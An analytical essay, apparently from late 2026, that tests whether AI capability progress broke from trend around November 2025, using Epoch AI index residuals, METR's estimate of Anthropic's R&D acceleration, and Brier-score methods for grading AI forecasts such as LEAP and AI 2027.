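Part of what people noticed in November may have been an earlier change in pace. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested how well eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, predicted four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test, so that curves would not score well merely by fitting the past.

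Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions.

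Epoch AI can't say exactly how fast progress became, because several other upward-bending curves fit nearly as well on each measure. It also can't isolate the cause, because developers started using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months. The term "reasoning" therefore refers to several changes.

The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, fourteen months before the November reports. Anyone who compared Opus 4.5 with the pace of 2019 to 2024 could therefore have mistaken the earlier acceleration for a new one. But Epoch AI used only curves that could bend upward or break once, so its analysis doesn't rule out a second break in November 2025.

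Epoch AI has published the index scores and release dates of more than a hundred models, which makes a second residual test possible. Seven reasoning models set records on the index between September 2024 and October 2025, and a line through their scores rises about 13 points a year. The table extends that line to the models released at the end of 2025 and also compares Opus 4.5 with earlier Claude models.

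| Release | Line fitted to | Predicted score | 95% interval | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | Seven records by any company | 153.1 | 149.0 to 157.2 | 153.1 |
| Opus 4.5, 24 November | Seven records by any company | 153.3 | 149.2 to 157.4 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December | Seven records by any company | 153.9 | 149.7 to 158.1 | 155.1 |
| Opus 4.5, 24 November | Seven Claude records since February 2024 | 149.4 | 145.6 to 153.1 | 150.0 |

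None of these releases broke from the trend. Opus 4.5 didn't set a record, and scored the same as GPT-5 had in August. But the index covers many kinds of tests, so a model that had improved mainly at programming could have changed programmers' work without standing out on the index.

The last row is the fairest comparison for people who had been using Claude all along, and it puts Opus 4.5 almost exactly on the line. The starting date matters here too. A line through only the four Claude records from earlier in 2025 predicts 147.6. Opus 4.5 scored 2.4 points above that, still well inside the interval.

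### Drawing the same clock again

People can run a residual test on a much smaller scale. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* describes a website where many models produce an analog clock from the same prompt, each limited to about 2,000 tokens. Most people can see at once whether a clock is right, and the fixed prompt rules out differences in prompting, a common confounder. The article notes that more computing power and a more specific prompt would produce a better clock, so changing either between releases could create a false jump in capability.

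Testing the November reports this way would require several clocks from each of several successive models, judged with the labels removed. Five attempts per model would be enough to reveal a very large change. If the old model fails all five and the new one succeeds at all five, equally good models would produce a split that uneven with a chance of 2 in 252, or 0.8%. Going from one success to four is much weaker evidence, because equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 21% of the time.

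Even a convincing result wouldn't establish a break in the trend, because steady improvement that crossed a threshold could also produce successive scores such as 0, 0, 1 and 5 out of five. The test would show when models became able to draw clocks, which is the kind of date users remember.

### Anthropic's pace after October 2025

The best evidence that something changed around the time of the reports comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined the scores of unreleased models. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

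According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval excludes 1, which would mean no change, but it covers only one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has about doubled in speed, and that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

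Outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR reached its conclusion after seeing that evidence, which gives the conclusion some weight, but it acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Public scores also suggest that progress sped up, but the size of the speedup depends on the endpoint. Claude's record scores on Epoch AI's index rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025. They then rose by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The ratio falls to 1.4 if the comparison ends with Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks later and scored slightly lower.

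The change may also have come later than October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, could explain the public models' scores, with the old pace before and after it. He thinks the scores of unreleased models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, rule this out. A jump and a faster pace can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph with both, and the pace after Mythos was 1.63 times the earlier pace.

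What forecasters should expect after a jump depends on its cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, whose title gives its estimate of the gain from Mythos Preview, suggests that Mythos may simply have been a larger model trained with more computation than the trend would predict. If so, later models could return to a slower pace. METR, which saw Anthropic's internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration over the whole year.

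nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation. When the pace of the whole industry doubled in 2024, the acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar. Anthropic's own pace then doubled in late 2025. Perhaps this was the same change, the large-scale training of reasoning models, arriving a year later at a second company. The record for the industry as a whole would then have sped up once, although the users of each company's models would have seen an acceleration at a different time.

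This fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers and the straight line in Epoch AI's records from September 2024 to June 2026. It would also explain why people who worked mainly in Claude Code were so impressed. It conflicts with METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. The conflict is weaker for the period of the November reports, because METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

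The assessment has already changed forecasts. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She calculates that doubling overall progress may require AI to speed up researchers' work about tenfold. The estimate of 1.9 is much better evidence than a collection of enthusiastic posts, but its range is 1.1 to 2.9, and any calculation based on it carries that uncertainty.

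### A positive result in November 2026

The same test can also clearly show a jump. Thirteen reasoning models set records on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026, and their scores rose by 14 points a year. Extending that trend to 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, predicts a score of 167.9, with a 95% interval from 164.8 to 171.0. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is above that interval.

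The gap between Fable 5.2's score and the trend is about six points, or five months of progress at the earlier pace. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the best models of mid-2026 extend about three points either way, so an error in Fable 5.2's score could account for perhaps half of the gap. Such an error is unlikely to explain the whole gap, especially as GPT-6.2 Astra, from a different company, is also at the top of the index. Willison was unsure whether Fable 5.2 was a jump or an ordinary improvement, but its score on this index was above this trend line.

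The result is also evidence that the industry as a whole sped up a second time, but this acceleration became visible in the records only in the second half of 2026, well after the reports about Opus 4.5.

### What the November reports got right

The reports were right that coding agents had become much more useful. The success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also found that the share of projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic sells these tools, and its *When AI builds itself* says that its best-known figure, an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. But even if the real gains were much smaller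 than these figures suggest, they would be large for six months.

The November 2025 reports were only roughly right about the date. Willison quotes a former chief executive of the consultancy Postlight, who wrote that Claude Code "in November suddenly got much better". But the figures from Tom's Hardware imply that Claude still failed about three-quarters of Anthropic's hardest tasks that month, and that most of the improvement came over the next six months.

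November brought an unusual number of releases. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, counts five times around then that the "best" model changed. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 all came out within eleven days. A programmer who had last tried a new model in August would have seen three and a half months of progress at once, which would have felt like a jump even if every model was exactly on the trend.

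The evidence available at the time did not justify the claim that progress had broken from its trend in November, and later evidence supports only a weaker version of that claim. Opus 4.5 was within the expected range on METR's time horizon and on the Epoch index. Anthropic's pace probably increased at some point between October 2025 and the following spring, but that is different from a sudden leap, and no single release could have revealed the change in pace.

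Suppose Anthropic's pace doubled from 13 points a year to 26 on the day it released Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would still have been on the old trend line, and later models would have risen above the line by about 1.1 points a month. Since the prediction interval extends about four points either way, it would have taken roughly four months for a new model to fall outside it. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was three points above the line through the earlier Claude records. That is consistent with a doubled pace, but it is also within the prediction interval. Karpathy wrote that same month that the change had come "not gradually", before these scores could have shown whether the pace had changed.

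## Scoring forecasts and the people who report jumps

Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that coding agents had improved "not gradually", but he didn't name a measurement that would show it, so nobody can mark the claim right or wrong. A claim log, which is a dated list of reported jumps, avoids this problem by restating each one as a prediction that someone can check later.

### Two posts rewritten as predictions

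An entry in the log should give the date, the exact tasks, the model and harness, a predicted success rate, a date for checking and a judge. The table has entries for Karpathy's report and for lc's complaint that new models had stopped improving ZeroPath's security scanner. Neither proposed these tests. The tasks and numbers are one reading of what they wrote, so whoever keeps the log should ask each person to approve or change their entry before testing starts.

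| | Karpathy's report | lc's report |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | March 2025 |
| Claim | Agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" | New models hardly help the scanner find more bugs |
| Tasks | 20 jobs drawn at random from his coding work in autumn 2025, restarted from the saved files | 200 confirmed vulnerabilities, none of them from the company's internal tests |
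| Systems | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, in the same version of Claude Code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude model, with equal time spent adapting the harness to each |
| Prediction | Opus 4.6 completes at least 14 jobs and Sonnet 4.5 at most 6 | The newer model finds fewer than 10 more vulnerabilities than the older one |
| Probability | For Karpathy to state | For lc to state |
| Checking date | 31 March 2026 | 30 September 2025 |
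| Judge | A programmer who doesn't know which model did which job | A security tester from outside the company |

The thresholds allow for luck. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would complete at least 14 of 20 jobs in 91% of such tests, while one that succeeds half the time would do so in 6%. Karpathy's "not gradually" is a claim about a trend, so it needs a separate entry.

Whether a forecast turns out to be right can depend on when it is checked. lc's prediction might well have come true in September 2025 and failed a year later, because later models were much better at finding vulnerabilities. Without a date, people can always defend a report of stagnation by saying it was true at the time, or a promised jump by saying it is still coming.

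### The Brier score

Probability forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) has a simple example. The company's superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting, gave the Democrat in Iowa a 52% chance, and the betting market Polymarket gave him 43%. He won, so the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.52)², or 0.23, and Polymarket scored (1 − 0.43)², or 0.32.

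Now take someone who gives an 80% chance that "this is a jump" after each of ten releases, of which three turn out to be jumps. The score is

(3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.46

Someone who says 30% every time scores

(3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21

The enthusiast scores much worse than a person who says 50% every time. A person who always says 30% knows how common jumps are but can't tell one release from another, so a useful forecaster has to beat that person's score. For instance, a forecaster who gives 70% to the three real jumps and 10% to the other seven releases scores 0.034.

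The squaring makes exaggeration costly. If an event has a true chance of 30% and someone says q, the expected score is

0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.3)²

which is lowest when q is 30%. Saying 80% adds 0.5², or 0.25, which is the whole difference between the two scores above.

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. On these ten releases, the person who always said 30% was perfectly calibrated, but giving every release the same probability didn't help anyone decide which to take seriously.

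Scores also depend on the judge. In a post, Rethink Priorities graded experts' 2016 forecasts of AI milestones. When the grader changed his mind about whether AI had reached two of the milestones, the experts' Brier score went from 0.19 to 0.21.

### How little ten claims settle

If seven of a person's ten claims come true, their long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. It takes about 50 settled claims to have an 80% chance of distinguishing, at p < 0.05, someone who is right 70% of the time from someone who is right half the time.

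Few public logs are that long. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 forecasts in September. Five had settled, and one of those had come true, which is compatible with a true success rate between 0.5% and 72%. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, such as Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, so even a much longer list wouldn't show how accurate quieter forecasters are.

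The State of AI Report, an annual review, has a longer record. Its writers have graded 69 of their own forecasts since 2018 and count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret, though, because how good it is depends on how likely the predicted events seemed at the time, and the forecasts don't include probabilities.

Probability scores are noisy too. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, but luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points, which was large enough to confirm in one season. In the Senate forecasts, one of the 16 races, Iowa, accounted for about two-fifths of the superforecasters' lead over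 Polymarket.

### Forecasts for 2025

The largest scored set of recent AI forecasts comes from a survey by the website AI Digest, described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

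| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
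| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents forecast three of the five benchmarks well, but they expected models to gain 27 points on Cybench, and models gained 47. Some had argued that AI companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores. The respondents underestimated revenue the most, and an outdated starting figure explains only part of that error. Even if the more optimistic respondents had started from the correct figure of about $6.4bn, the threefold growth they assumed would have given only $19bn.

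Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result on the benchmarks, which is decent calibration, but only 58% did on revenue. The 900 or so ranges covered only seven results, and one surprising result can make most of the ranges for that question wrong, so this is closer to seven tests of calibration than to 900.

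The survey was still open when OpenAI announced o3, a real jump that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. People overreacted slightly, but ignoring the news would have left them much further off. The analyst overreacted more, and in May 2025 expected a score clearly above 50%.

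The starting figure may explain part of that overreaction. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, while Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question, never got more than 18.7% from o3.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the eighth round, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest task that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, on METR's measure. The record when the round opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

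A simple trend line could have done better, depending on where it started. If we count growth only from the day the survey opened, METR's doubling time since 2019 (196 days) gives 3.7 hours by the end of the year, and its doubling time since 2023 (131 days) gives 5.8 hours. The panel's medians were close to the slower trend.

In October, Todd (2026) graded a range of forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panellist, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists predicted, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90bn by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100bn by July.

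Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This fits the AI Forecast Ledger's list of misses, three of which came from such leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* instead found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on 38 questions set in 2022, but those questions also covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear war.

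Grading year-end forecasts in October tends to exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated. A forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as the actual result passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. Todd's own forecast of $225bn in revenue may yet prove too high. But this bias can't explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath, and it doesn't affect the forecasts for 2025.

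The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, came about 28 years earlier. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.86.

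The panellists did expect only small effects on economic output and employment so far, and Todd thinks they were right. They have since raised their ratings of AI's likely importance by 2040. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the pace of real events with the scenario's. For example, OpenAI was worth $300bn when *AI 2027* came out, and the scenario had a leading company worth $500bn by June. OpenAI reached that value in October, after roughly six months instead of two, so on this measure events moved at about a third of the predicted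 pace.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress on the quantitative predictions in *AI 2027* was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90% in August. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated the pace of progress, while most surveys underestimated it.

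The result depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Averaging all 15 individual predictions in February gave 75%, but the AI Futures Project preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. The grade for time horizons depends even more on what the graders count as the prediction. METR's measurements moved at 1.04 times the pace the forecasters say their model implied, but at 0.66 times the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error. A claim log should include a grade for the version that readers saw and list the corrected version separately.

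*AI 2027* can't have a Brier score because it is a single story without probabilities. Todd points out that it showed the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts. Progress somewhat slower than the scenario is therefore roughly what they expected.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. If the estimate is right, that forecast's Brier score is at least 0.92. But METR's estimate is too uncertain to mark the forecast wrong yet.

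The group's revisions can also be used to test its calibration. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it. Lifland and his colleagues moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in April, August and November 2026. Three revisions in the same direction may mean that they reacted too little to each piece of news, but if each direction were equally likely every time, three revisions would all go the same way one time in four.

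### Cotra's forecast and her revision

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had placed third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, published forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of December was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours.

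She also named five tasks that she was about 80% confident AI would be able to do by then, and five that she was about as confident it still wouldn't. This is close to the form a claim log needs, and few people who report jumps do anything like it. One of the five tasks she expected AI to fail was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The results that OpenAI and Anthropic published that autumn make this forecast a miss. If the other four hold, she will have got four out of five right, as many as she expected, with a Brier score of 0.16 on that group.

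On 5 March, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative and that she now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. In the follow-up on Planned Obsolescence, she explained that she didn't take METR's figure literally, but couldn't believe that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

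She also gave weight to reports of agents writing a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). These were anecdotes, but she used them alongside a measurement. Because she left the January figures up and gave a number to replace them, anyone can score both forecasts. Her January median was too low, since GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours (a working week) is near the top of her original range. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a model on trend would reach about 85 hours by the end of December, so her March forecast may prove slightly too high.

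Her January forecast was a compromise between two trends. She noted that the pace since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised this to 24 in case the recent pace was faster. Extending METR's first-suite trends from Opus 4.5 gives about 26 hours if the trend starts in 2023 and about 62 if it starts in 2024. Todd says he made the same compromise in his early forecasts, which were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. It was reasonable at the time to doubt that the faster trend would last.

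Simple extrapolation can also underestimate progress. Cotra predicted a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, essentially by extending the existing trend of 15.5 points a year from a top score of 154. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 with seven weeks of the year left.

Nobody has systematically compared trend extrapolation with expert forecasts, but forecasters who ignore the trend seem to do badly. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why people underestimated scores on Cybench, since many of those who explained their forecasts said the test was hard but didn't extrapolate from past scores.

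Last year's forecasting errors are a poor guide to this year's. Cotra found that her forecasts for 2025 had been too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on revenue. If she had lowered her 2026 benchmark forecasts to compensate, they would have been even further off.

### Questions that resolve without the ability

A forecaster can be right about what AI is able to do and still lose points for mispredicting a benchmark score. Some people in the AI Digest survey predicted low scores on OSWorld because they thought models were bad at interpreting what is on a screen. But according to Epoch AI, models can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, so poor vision doesn't necessarily lead to a low score.

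FrontierMath has a similar weakness, since a model can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument without proving it. OSWorld's maintainers also keep changing its tasks, so people made forecasts about one version of the test and were scored on a slightly different one.

Other questions depend on decisions by companies or on opinion. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' danger ratings. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would go from "medium" to "high", and it did. But respondents were forecasting both what the models could do and what OpenAI would admit. A question about persuasion became void because OpenAI dropped that category.

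One question in LEAP is when more than half of its panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, so the answer depends on how they interpret the definition. Commenters discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute had to correct its account of another question that depended on people's later judgement.

Some questions take years to settle. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that 69 of 111 questions from a project begun in 2019 had clear answers by June 2023. Rethink Priorities warns that accuracy on short-term questions may not predict accuracy on long-term ones, which usually matter most to people forecasting advanced AI.

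### Scoring the people who report jumps

People who write that something "just works now" rarely give a probability, and without one their claim can't be given a Brier score. If the person keeping the log decides that the phrase means 95%, the score will partly measure that person's guess. Asking the reporter for a probability is better, and they may well choose a lower number when someone is going to check it.

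If the person doesn't answer, the keeper can at least say in advance what would change the verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for an influential essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. The three predictions rated as on track shouldn't yet count as successes.

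A log can also show how informative someone's reports are, even if the reports include no probabilities. Suppose three of ten releases were jumps, judged by how far they rose above the earlier trend. An enthusiast announced a jump after all three, but also after five of the seven ordinary releases. The likelihood ratio of the enthusiast's announcements is 1 ÷ (5/7), or 1.4, so the next one should raise the probability of a jump only from 30% to 38%. A more cautious user announced two of the three jumps and had one false alarm. This user's ratio is about 4.7, so their next announcement should raise the probability from 30% to 67%.

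The enthusiast never missed a jump, so if they tried a release and said nothing, that would be evidence that it wasn't a jump. The log therefore has to include releases that people tried and didn't comment on, and whoever keeps it should choose whom to follow before seeing what they post.

Ten releases are too few to estimate either ratio with confidence. One false alarm in seven is compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 58%. If a new model arrives every six weeks and a person makes one claim about each, collecting 50 claims will take almost six years. The models, and probably the person's work, will have changed completely by then.

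It is faster to ask the person to predict the results of 20 named tasks for each release. These predictions aren't independent, because a model that is better than the person expected will probably beat several of them at once. With a correlation of 0.3, the 20 predictions count as about three independent ones, so collecting the equivalent of 50 independent claims would take about two years.
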